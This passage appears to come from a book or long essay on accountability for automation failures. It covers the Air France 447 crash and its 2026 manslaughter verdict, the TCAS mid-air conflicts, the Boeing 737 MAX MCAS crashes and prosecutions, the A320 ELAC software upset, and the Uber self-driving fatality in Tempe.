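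The other pilot saw that they were climbing and told the pilot flying several times to descend. He lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. At 2:10:51 a synthetic voice began calling "stall". The warning went on for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. During that time the pilot flying applied full thrust and pulled the nose up again.

The BEA suggests several reasons why they may have missed or disbelieved it:

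- An altitude alert had been sounding for 34 of the previous 46 seconds.
- The warning had already sounded twice, very briefly, and may have seemed false.
- The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot where to steer, had disappeared and then come back with an instruction to climb.
- The screen listed one failure after another, but no message stated that the speed readings were unreliable.
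- The pilot flying may have thought that the aircraft couldn't stall, which was true only in normal law.

The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. At 2:11:37 the pilot on the left said he was taking control, but his colleague took it back almost immediately without a word.

When the captain returned a few seconds later, the stall warning stopped, although the stall had become much worse. The angle of attack was now above 40 degrees, but the measured speeds had fallen below 60 knots, and Airbus had designed the computers to treat angle-of-attack readings as invalid below that speed to prevent false warnings. About half a minute later, the pilot flying correctly pushed the nose down. The readings became valid again, and the warning restarted. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that pushing the nose down had caused the stall.

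The warning came back ten times before the aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. Its nose was still pointing 16 degrees up.

Linked control columns might have shown the pilot on the left that his colleague was still pulling back, but it isn't clear that this would have been enough, because he already knew they were climbing and had told his colleague to descend. The criticism of training is better supported. Airline training had covered the approach to a stall only at low altitude, in exercises where the pilots knew what was coming. Airbus's training manual called practice in recovering from unusual attitudes superfluous because the aircraft had protections. Automation had taken away the pilots' practice, much as Bainbridge had warned it would in factories.

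### The earlier icing incidents

Other crews had lost their speed readings before. The BEA studied 13 cases on A330s and A340s in detail, four of them at Air France, and knew of several more for which it had too little data. Airbus heard about 16 incidents between February 2005 and March 2009 in which ice or water had probably blocked at least two probes. Nine of them happened in 2008. In December 2008 Airbus gave EASA a count of 17 for 2003 to 2008. These counts overlap, so they can't be added together.

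All 13 crews in the BEA's study kept their aircraft under control, which seems to count against the pilots of flight 447. But the BEA found no sign that any of the 13 had followed the procedure for unreliable speed readings, which is to switch off the automation and hold a set pitch and thrust. Four crews hadn't recognised the problem. The stall warning sounded in nine cases, and many crews thought it was false. The 13 crews seem to have survived mainly because they left the aircraft more or less level or chose to descend.

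A 2003 incident at the Brazilian airline TAM, which the BEA considered separately, was more like the Air France crash. After at least two probes iced up, both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them as far as it would go. The stall warning sounded several times. These pilots responded by pushing the nose down hard, and their altitude changed by less than 600 feet.

In 2001 the French civil aviation authority, the DGAC, ordered airlines to remove the A330's original probes by the end of 2003, probably because ice crystals or water had been getting into them. Airlines could choose between two replacements, and the aircraft that flew as flight 447 had the one made by Thales. The certification standard for icing covered supercooled water up to 30,000 feet, but not ice crystals at 35,000 feet. Airbus's own tests were stricter and included ice crystals, but no wind tunnel could reproduce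 all the conditions an aircraft might meet.

In September 2007 Airbus recommended a newer Thales probe and told airlines that it performed better in severe icing. Airbus dropped this claim from a revised notice in November 2008. In February 2009 Thales compared the two models and found that the newer one did perform better in the icing conditions it tested.

The airline Air Caraïbes lost speed readings on two flights and decided to replace the probes on all its A330s. Its director wrote to the DGAC, which asked EASA in September 2008 whether it would make the change compulsory. EASA discussed this with Airbus in December and again in March. The BEA counts three further incidents at the start of 2009, but nobody reported a new case at the March meeting. On 30 March 2009, nine weeks before the crash, EASA wrote that it would not require airlines to change the probes.

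Both Airbus and EASA rated the loss of speed readings as "major", the second-lowest of four levels of severity. They assumed that crews had a procedure and had trained to use it. The 13 cases suggest that this assumption was wrong, though the BEA put that evidence together only after the crash. Because of the rating, Airbus didn't have to report each incident to EASA. Airbus itself received reports of individual incidents, and concluded each time that the aircraft's systems had worked as designed. This was probably true, but it didn't show whether the pilots could respond correctly.

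Air France had told its pilots about some of the incidents. All three pilots of flight 447 had practised handling a loss of speed readings in a simulator during the previous six months. But they were expecting the simulated failure, which happened at low altitude and without the many messages they would face over the Atlantic. Air France decided in late April 2009 to fit the newer probes to its A330s, and the first batch arrived six days before the crash. At the end of August, EASA banned the older Thales probe from A330s and A340s.

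### Who answered for the crash

The pilots took much of the early blame. The BEA's summary lists six events that led to the accident. The first is the loss of consistent speed readings, and the other five are things the crew did or failed to do. Flying's *The Final Chapter* said that almost all the events in the report had to do with crew training and expectations. This coverage led Elish to treat the crash as a moral crumple zone. The full report also criticises the cockpit displays, the simulators and the way regulators supervised the airline, and it makes 41 safety recommendations.

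In France, prosecutors can charge a company with involuntary manslaughter. They have to prove both that it was at fault and that its fault caused the deaths. The case against Airbus and Air France changed direction several times:

- **2019.** The investigating judges dismissed the case for lack of evidence, and the families appealed.
- **2023.** After a trial at which the prosecutors themselves argued against conviction, a Paris court acquitted both companies. It found that they had been negligent and were liable in civil law, but that nobody had proved a certain causal link to the crash. The prosecutors then appealed.
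- **2025.** At a second trial, which lasted eight weeks, the prosecutors asked the court to convict both companies.
- **21 May 2026.** The Paris Court of Appeal found both companies guilty and fined each of them €225,000, the maximum.

AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reports that the court held Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible" in a judgment of more than 400 pages. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes that included the pilots' actions.

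Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026) gives the fullest account of the court's reasons. The court found that Airbus had underestimated how serious the probe failures were and hadn't properly informed the airlines that used the probes. It also found that Air France had given its pilots unsuitable training for this danger and had paid too little attention to its own repeated incidents. The court accepted that the pilots might have made mistakes, but found that they were poorly equipped to deal with an extremely complex failure, had done all they could, and deserved no reproach.

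The pilots' union SNPL (2026), in *Crash du vol AF447*, welcomed the ruling as proof that the accident wasn't caused by an isolated human error alone. The union was a party to the case and had long argued this. Some Brazilian families were disappointed that no executives had been charged, according to the aviation magazine Airways.

*Vol AF447* (Dagouret, 2026) reported on the day of the verdict that both companies had announced they would appeal to the Court of Cassation. France's highest court for criminal matters decides whether the appeal court applied the law correctly, without re-examining the facts. It can uphold the conviction, annul it or order another trial. Airbus (2026) justified its appeal partly by pointing out that the verdict contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the position of the prosecutors at the first trial. Its statement did not mention that the prosecutors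 had since changed their minds. *Crash du Rio-Paris* (Zougmore, 2026) reports that by 2025 they considered both companies criminally responsible despite the pilots' errors.

The fines are unlikely to affect either company's decisions about safety. Each is less than €1,000 per victim, and Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) equates it to a few minutes of the company's revenue. In the economic models discussed earlier, such a small sum would hardly affect a company's decision about whether to replace a faulty part. The damage to the companies' reputations and the 17 years they have spent in court may matter more.

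### Why investigators and judges reached different conclusions

The investigators and the judges agreed on most of the facts, including that ice blocked the probes, the pilots pulled the nose up, and similar failures had happened before. The BEA does not assign blame. When it lists the pilot's inputs as a cause, it means only that the aircraft would not have stalled without them, which its simulation supports. A court can accept that finding and still decide that the pilot wasn't at fault, because people can cause an accident through mistakes that their training and equipment made likely.

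The two French courts disagreed mainly about causation. If Air France had trained its crews to handle a sudden loss of speed readings at high altitude, the pilots of flight 447 would have had a better chance of surviving, but nobody can be certain that they would have. The 2023 court required certainty that the companies' negligence had caused the deaths, and didn't find it. The appeal court considered the companies' faults together, as they built up over the years, and treated the pilots' errors as one result of those faults.

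The BEA's report gives some support to the appeal court here. Its human factors team asked whether another crew would have behaved the same way, and found that other crews might well have ignored the first brief stall warnings too, since several already had. A company that knows its safeguard depends on pilots reacting correctly can't easily treat their failure to react as an unrelated event.

The report is harder to reconcile with the court's view that the pilots deserved no reproach. The BEA could not fully explain why the pilot flying kept the nose up, and his colleague had recognised the climb and told him to descend. The TAM crew had made a similar mistake and corrected it. Still, blame depends on what a person had a real chance to know and prevent. The pilot had 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning, with false readings for much of that time.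 Airbus had years of incident reports, and Air France had four cases of its own.

By the same standard, "solely" also seems too strong because EASA and the DGAC, neither of which was a defendant, knew about the blocked probes too. EASA had reviewed the incidents with Airbus twice in the six months before the crash and decided in writing not to require new probes.

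## Aviation failures that repeated and one that was caught early

Airbus and EASA knew before Air France flight 447 that ice could block the speed probes, and they relied on pilots to cope. Authorities also relied on pilots after two Japanese airliners nearly collided in 2001 and after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2018. Both failures happened again, killing 71 people over Germany in 2002 and 157 in Ethiopia in 2019. But when an Airbus A320 suddenly dropped its nose in October 2025 and injured 22 people, Airbus and the regulators changed the software across the fleet within weeks.

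### How TCAS keeps two aircraft apart

Controllers on the ground keep aircraft apart, and the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is the backup if they fail. It needs no ground equipment. Airliners carry a transponder, a radio that answers queries with the aircraft's altitude. TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, works out where each one is heading, and recalculates every second how soon each will be at its closest.

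BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German report on the 2002 collision, describes what happens above 20,000 feet:

1. About 48 seconds before the closest point, a synthetic voice calls "traffic, traffic". The pilots look for the other aircraft but don't manoeuvre.
2. At about 35 seconds, the TCAS units in the two aircraft coordinate by radio and pick opposite directions. One crew hears "climb, climb" and the other "descend, descend".
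3. Each pilot should disconnect the autopilot and begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, aiming for 1,500 feet a minute.
4. If the aircraft are still too close, the order becomes "increase climb" or "increase descent", at 2,500 feet a minute.

A pilot who manoeuvres against a TCAS order is more dangerous than one who ignores it and stays level. Suppose two aircraft are at the same height, and both pilots take the full five seconds to react. In the remaining 30 seconds, one climbs about 750 feet and the other descends about 750 feet, so they pass about 1,500 feet apart. If one crew stays level, they still pass about 750 feet apart. But if one crew obeys and the other does the opposite at the same rate, both aircraft move in the same direction and stay at the same height.

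### Opposite orders over Japan and Germany

On 31 January 2001, a trainee controller in Japan saw that two Japan Airlines aircraft, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10, were converging. He meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but mixed up the flight numbers and told the 747 instead. TCAS then ordered the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain followed the controller and the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The 747's captain saw the DC-10 in time to dive beneath it, and the aircraft missed each other by about 135 metres. The two aircraft were carrying 677 people, and the dive injured 100 of those on the 747. Japan called for measures to prevent a repeat, but ICAO didn't act on this until after the next case.

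Seventeen months later, a Tupolev Tu-154 was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft was flying to Brussels with two pilots aboard. Both were at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, on Lake Constance, under the same controller in Zurich. The BFU reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders and the Tupolev's TCAS memory.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
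|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warned both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller began telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend, and both began to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeated his instruction, then gave the wrong position for the 757 |
| 22 | TCAS ordered the 757 to descend faster, and its crew complied |
| 13 | The 757's crew reported their TCAS descent, but the controller didn't hear it |
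| 8 | TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet |

A copilot on the Tupolev, who had no official role on the flight, pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. He had reasons to think the controller's instructions took priority. The Tupolev's manual described following those instructions correctly as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision, although it also prohibited manoeuvring against TCAS. The equipment maker's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. ICAO's procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". The Tupolev's crew had passed a course on TCAS but had never practised with it in a simulator, and Russia didn't yet require TCAS on domestic flights.

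The controller couldn't see TCAS's orders because no link sent them to the ground. When he saw the Tupolev descending, he thought he had solved the problem and turned to another aircraft.

TCAS could already reverse its orders, but only under conditions meant to stop it from changing direction too often. One was that the aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. At Überlingen, both aircraft descended with less than 100 feet between their altitudes, so TCAS never reversed its orders. Instead, it ordered the 757 to descend faster. The crew complied, which brought them closer to the Tupolev.

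The controller had noticed the conflict about a minute too late to keep the required separation. He was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, an unofficial arrangement that his managers had tolerated for years. He had been busy with a delayed flight into a nearby airport, and a faulty phone line made its landing harder to coordinate. The visual alert that should have warned him of the conflict was unavailable. Controllers in Karlsruhe received an alert two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich eleven times but couldn't get through.

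### What changed after Überlingen, and who answered

The BFU listed the late instruction and the Tupolev crew's manoeuvre against TCAS as the immediate causes. It also named underlying causes, including that ICAO's rules were incomplete and partly contradictory and that managers tolerated a single controller at night. In November 2003, ICAO changed its procedures so that pilots must follow a TCAS order even if a controller says the opposite.

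A later version of TCAS, 7.1, can also reverse its orders when two aircraft are close in height and both climbing or both descending. At Überlingen it could have told the 757 to climb, making the Tupolev's descent the correct manoeuvre. European rules required existing airliners to have the new version by December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision. The rule on whom to obey changed much sooner than the equipment, but it depended on every crew remembering it under pressure, while the new logic helps when a crew forgets.

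Opposite orders seem to have caused no later collision between airliners, but TCAS still cannot coordinate with an aircraft it can't detect. In 2006 a business jet and a Gol airliner collided over Brazil because the jet's transponder had stopped transmitting. All 154 people on the airliner died.

Japan prosecuted the trainee controller and his supervisor, who had failed to correct the mistake. A Tokyo court acquitted them in 2006, but a higher court convicted both of professional negligence in 2008 and gave them suspended prison sentences. Japan's Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 2010, with one judge dissenting. By then, ICAO had changed the rule that had made their mistake so dangerous. The trainee had made a mistake, but he had no way to know that TCAS was about to order the opposite of his instruction.

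The Zurich controller never stood trial. In February 2004, before the BFU published its report, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed the controller at his home. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the controller's employer, the Swiss air navigation company Skyguide, accepted the report's criticism of its training and safety management. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide. Three received suspended prison sentences and one was fined. The court acquitted four other employees.

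The Swiss convictions fit the idea of responsibility for earlier control better than the Japanese ones. The managers couldn't have separated the aircraft that night, but they had years to put a second controller in the room. Neither country convicted anyone for leaving the rules on TCAS unclear. Those rules came from an international body and many national authorities, and none of them had caused the conflict alone, which is another example of the problem of many hands.

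### How MCAS pushed the nose down

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. They tend to push the nose up when the angle of attack is already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so the aircraft would handle like older 737s. MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots normally adjust the stabiliser, or "trim" it, so they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column.

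In the original version, one bad sensor could start the following sequence:

1. An angle-of-attack sensor wrongly indicates that the nose is too high. The aircraft has two such sensors, but MCAS uses only one on any given flight and so can't detect the disagreement.
2. If the flaps are up and the autopilot is off, MCAS moves the stabiliser nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds.
3. The pilot pulls back on the column, which doesn't stop MCAS, and presses a trim switch, which does.
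4. Five seconds after the pilot releases the switch, MCAS starts again because the reading is still too high.

The cycle could repeat until the crew turned off the electric trim with two switches on the centre console. The pilots therefore had final authority over MCAS, but to use it they had to work out what was happening, and Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals.

Boeing also had to assume how fast pilots would react. In an internal document, it gave a typical time of about four seconds, during which MCAS moves the stabiliser by just over one degree. Boeing warned in the same document that taking more than ten seconds to react could be catastrophic. A committee of the US House of Representatives later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator.

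Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". Before flight 447, Airbus and EASA had given the same rating to the loss of speed readings. Both ratings relied on the assumption that the crew would respond correctly. That assumption was even weaker for the MAX, because its crews had never heard of MCAS.

### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

The first 737 MAX crash repeated a failure from the aircraft's previous flight. In late October 2018, mechanics at the Indonesian airline Lion Air replaced an angle-of-attack sensor on the nearly new aircraft. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had calibrated it badly. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, turned off the electric trim and flew on to Jakarta. Their report didn't fully describe what had happened,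 and the aircraft took off with the same fault the next morning, 29 October, and crashed.

The new crew did not find the switches. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who trimmed too little to hold the nose up. Wise (2026) reports in *The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall* that flight 610 hit the sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

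Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive in which it described the symptoms and told crews to use the existing runaway stabiliser procedure, including the two switches. The directive didn't name MCAS, but Boeing did in a message to airlines a few days later. Boeing began work on a software fix, and the aircraft kept flying.

In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or one every two or three years. A House committee made the estimate public a year later. According to the committee's chairman, the staff had assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and respond correctly within ten seconds.

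An average spread over decades can make a few months' delay look acceptable, especially while the fleet is small. The estimate also depended on how crews would perform, and the evidence on that was poor. Of the two Lion Air crews that had faced the failure, one saved the aircraft with an extra pilot's help and the other died. Two flights are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but they gave little reason to assume that only one crew in 100 would fail.

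Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, 132 days after the Lion Air crash. One of its angle-of-attack sensors failed almost immediately, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The crew turned off the electric trim, as the directive required. They then needed to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand, but the aircraft was flying so fast, with its engines still near takeoff power, that the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn. They switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff.

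The Ethiopian investigators concentrated on MCAS. The American NTSB agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down but objected that the Ethiopian report gave too little attention to the crew, who had left the thrust high. The crew might have survived if they had slowed down. But the remedy was weak, even if a better crew could have carried it out, because it required pilots to do many things correctly within a few minutes while they were trying to stop a dive and several alarms were sounding.

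Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide within days, and the FAA did not let it fly again until November 2020. Boeing made several changes:

- MCAS now compares both sensors and shuts off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.
- It can't move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column.
- The two flight control computers check each other's commands.
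- An alert tells the crew when the sensors disagree.
- Pilots must train for MCAS failures in a simulator.

Five of these changes reduce what the crew has to diagnose or overcome without help. This is the main difference from the 2018 directive, which left the aircraft unchanged and required more of the pilots. No later crash has involved MCAS. In the MAX's best-known accident since then, in January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft because bolts were missing.

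### The criminal case against Boeing

In January 2021, federal prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States over what it had told the FAA about MCAS. They did not accuse the company of causing the deaths. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing met certain conditions and paid $2.5 billion. The payment included $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, $500 million for a fund for the victims' families, and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million.

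Prosecutors charged only one individual over the crashes, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX. They accused him of misleading the FAA's training specialists about MCAS, which helped to keep it out of the manuals. His lawyers argued that Boeing and the government were making him a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury in Texas acquitted him after less than two hours of deliberation. The verdict meant that prosecutors hadn't proved Forkner committed fraud, not that the FAA had good information. Boeing's former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, lost his job in December 2019. He later paid $1 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle regulators' claims that he had misled investors.

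In 2024, prosecutors found that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal. After a change of administration, the Justice Department signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing on 29 May 2025, according to the department's *United States v. Boeing Company*. Hoodline's *Boeing Crash Families Shot Down as Appeals Court Slams Door on Case* (2026) reports that Boeing would pay or invest more than $1.1 billion, including about $444.5 million for the victims' families.

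O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025 because he thought he had no power to refuse. But he wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", according to The Daily Record's *US appeals court upholds decision to dismiss Boeing criminal case* (2026). The plan for checking Boeing's compliance is open to the same criticism. Boeing had already broken an earlier agreement, yet Fortune (2025) reports that it may choose its own compliance consultant and will have no independent monitor.

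Some of the families appealed. The Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, ruled on 31 March that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights as crime victims. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, objected in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now called it too late. Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reports that the court refused in May to rehear the appeals, saying it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal. The two crashes have therefore led to no criminal conviction in the United States, of Boeing or anyone else.

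Boeing has paid far more than the €225,000 fines that Airbus and Air France received over flight 447. But the MAX was already flying again when prosecutors announced the first agreement, so the criminal case can't explain why Boeing redesigned MCAS. The grounding had given the company a much stronger reason, because it couldn't deliver the aircraft. In January 2020, Boeing put the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion.

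### One upset and 6,000 aircraft

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising on autopilot from Cancún to Newark in smooth air when the nose dropped. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes the board's records, reports a drop of about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries. The autopilot stayed on and recovered within about five seconds, so the pilots had almost no chance to intervene. They diverted to Tampa and landed safely.

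The A320 has two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, which move the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. One computer normally controls these surfaces while the other monitors the first. JetBlue traced the fault to ELAC 2 and replaced the unit, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. The replacement would have fixed only that aircraft, but Airbus suspected a recent software version, L104, which other A320s were also using.

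On 28 November, 29 days after the upset, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls need. EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives the same day. Airlines had to replace the affected computers or return them to the previous software, L103+, before the next passenger flight. The regulators feared that in the worst case a false command could overload the aircraft's structure and break it up.

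Airbus counted around 6,000 aircraft that might be affected. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft but estimated that only about 550 might need work. It put the labour at three hours and $255 per aircraft but gave no figure for parts or cancelled flights. In a December update, Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed work.

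### What investigators have found since

High-energy particles from space constantly strike the atmosphere and sometimes reach the electronics in an aircraft. A particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory, turning a 1 into a 0 or the reverse, without damaging the chip. The stored value is then wrong, but an engineer who examines the computer later will find nothing broken.

*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes the usual defences. Several computers can do the same calculation and outvote one that gets it wrong, and software can keep spare copies of important values. Daniels, an engineer who has written safety-critical software for nearly 45 years, worked on the landing gear of the Airbus A380, where the team stored three copies of each critical value so that the software could detect and repair a corrupted one. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function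 without enough of this protection, but calls any explanation a guess until investigators publish more.

By August 2026 the NTSB had not issued its final report. According to Wise, Airbus engineers ruled out the alternatives, then concluded that a bit had flipped and that L104 had failed to catch the error. Wise traces the particle that flipped the bit to an exploding star, whereas Airbus blamed the sun. The remedy is much the same in either case, because the software has to cope with the flipped bit. But since the engineers reached their explanation by elimination, it could be wrong if they overlooked another possible cause.

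A lawsuit offers one of those alternatives. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which made the computers. They allege that JetBlue knew of a recurring glitch when one ELAC took over from the other. Their lawyers note that French experts pointed to a switchover and didn't list solar radiation as a likely cause. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* says that the dive "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover", but this repeats preliminary information from the American authorities. The wording also describes only when the dive happened, and a flipped bit could have led to the switchover.

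If the passengers are right about earlier glitches, the A320 failure was not caught the first time it happened. And if those glitches happened with the older software, going back to it might not prevent another. So far, the timing supports Airbus's explanation. Daniels points out that the upset came soon after the new version's release, which would be quite a coincidence if the software had nothing to do with it.

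EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, still calls the ELAC malfunction a "possible contributing factor". It keeps the ban on L104 in the affected aircraft and allows airlines to install approved later versions as well as L103+. It reports no second upset. As with Qantas flight 72, the manufacturer could act before anyone had proved the cause. It is less clear who is responsible. Thales told Reuters that it wasn't responsible for the software that the function in question depended on, and no court has decided the passengers' claims.

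### Comparing the three responses

| | TCAS | 737 MAX | A320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What failed | Crews obeyed conflicting orders | MCAS acted repeatedly on one bad sensor | A computer ordered a dive, probably after a data error |
| Who had control | Pilots, under unclear rules | Pilots, if they used the switches in time | Autopilot, with no time for pilots to act |
| Response to the first event | No change to ICAO's rule | A pilot procedure, after 9 days | A return to older software, from day 29 |
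| Repeat | After 17 months | After 132 days | None in EASA's July 2026 account |
| Who answered | Two controllers and four managers | Boeing, by paying; Forkner was acquitted | Nobody so far; a lawsuit is under way |

The A320 response took longer to start than the FAA's directive on the MAX. As far as anyone can tell, it worked better because it changed the aircraft and not just the instructions to pilots. In the repeat formula, the grounding stopped further encounters while the new software was being removed.

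But Airbus also had an easier problem. It could go back to a version airlines had already flown, and the work took about three hours. Boeing couldn't just delete MCAS, because the MAX needed it to meet the handling rules. ICAO had to get many countries to agree on one rule. These differences help explain why a complete fix took longer in the earlier cases, though they don't explain why regulators let the MAX carry passengers in the meantime.

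Luck also made the A320 case look better. If the first dive had been steeper, people might have died, and the same 29-day response would look slow. The number of deaths is a poor measure of how well a company learns from one event, because it depends partly on how severe the event was.

The cases are also a biased sample. Two are here because people died when the failure repeated, and the third because the response was unusually quick. Regulators often ask pilots to follow a new procedure while engineers prepare a repair, and when this works there is no crash and hardly anyone writes about it. These three cases therefore can't show how often such remedies fail. Researchers would need to count all the remedies, including the ones that worked.

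These cases can still disprove a general assumption. Ethiopian 302 alone shows that a published procedure doesn't guarantee a safe recovery, even when a crew carries out part of it. Cases with good recordings can also show how a failure happened. Flight recorder data establish the sequence at Überlingen and the role of MCAS about as firmly as accident evidence can, but the A320 explanation is still an inference.

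Individual cases can also mislead people about which part of a design to fix. The MAX showed the need for more than one sensor, but what the software does when sensors disagree matters too. A Lufthansa A321 had three sensors in 2014, and its software rejected the good one because the two faulty ones agreed. When sensors disagree on the MAX, the redesigned MCAS shuts off and leaves the pilot to fly, which is safe only because the plane can be flown without it.

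In autumn 2026, another fault in the MAX raised the same choice between changing the software and instructing pilots. A routine software update could disengage some autopilot functions when a crew changed the planned path after an aborted landing. Asianet Newsable's *Boeing 737 MAX Software Glitch Does Not Pose In-Flight Safety Issue* reports that the FAA found no unsafe condition, because pilots kept full control and the cockpit indications were clear. Boeing and the FAA would tell airlines how to recognise and handle the problem. Neither reason applied to the original MCAS, so relying on pilots is easier to defend in this case. Some industry officials still worried about overloading crews at low altitude in bad weather, and Southwest and United asked Boeing to deliver their new aircraft with the older software.

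## Crashes of cars that a human was supervising

Airline pilots train for failures, even if the training is sometimes poor. Most people who supervise a car's automation have had no such training, and they usually have only a few seconds to respond. In several well-documented fatal crashes, that would probably have been enough time for an attentive driver, but the drivers don't seem to have been watching the road. Courts and regulators had to decide how much to blame the drivers and how much to blame the companies whose designs let drivers stop paying attention.

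### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own driving software hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The test operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The table follows the car's own data, as set out in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

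| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Treated her as stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Alternated between those two predictions |
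| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Placed her in the car's path and held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually |

Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

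The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software failed to predict where she was going. Whenever it changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object with no known movement as she walked steadily across the road. Uber had also not accounted for people crossing away from crosswalks, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

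After detecting an emergency, the software waited another second before acting. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second the software checked the hazard, and the operator was supposed to take over, but the car gave her no alert. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash altogether, not just to make it less severe. Braking at 0.7g from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the collision speed from 39 mph to roughly 20.

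The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

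Vasquez looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. An account in her name was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB found that nothing blocked her view of Herzberg and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

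Vasquez's job also made it easy to stop paying attention. She had ridden the same route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. Uber had put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Its self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager. A camera filmed every operator, but managers seldom checked the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. They had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's videos.

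The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did as contributing factors.

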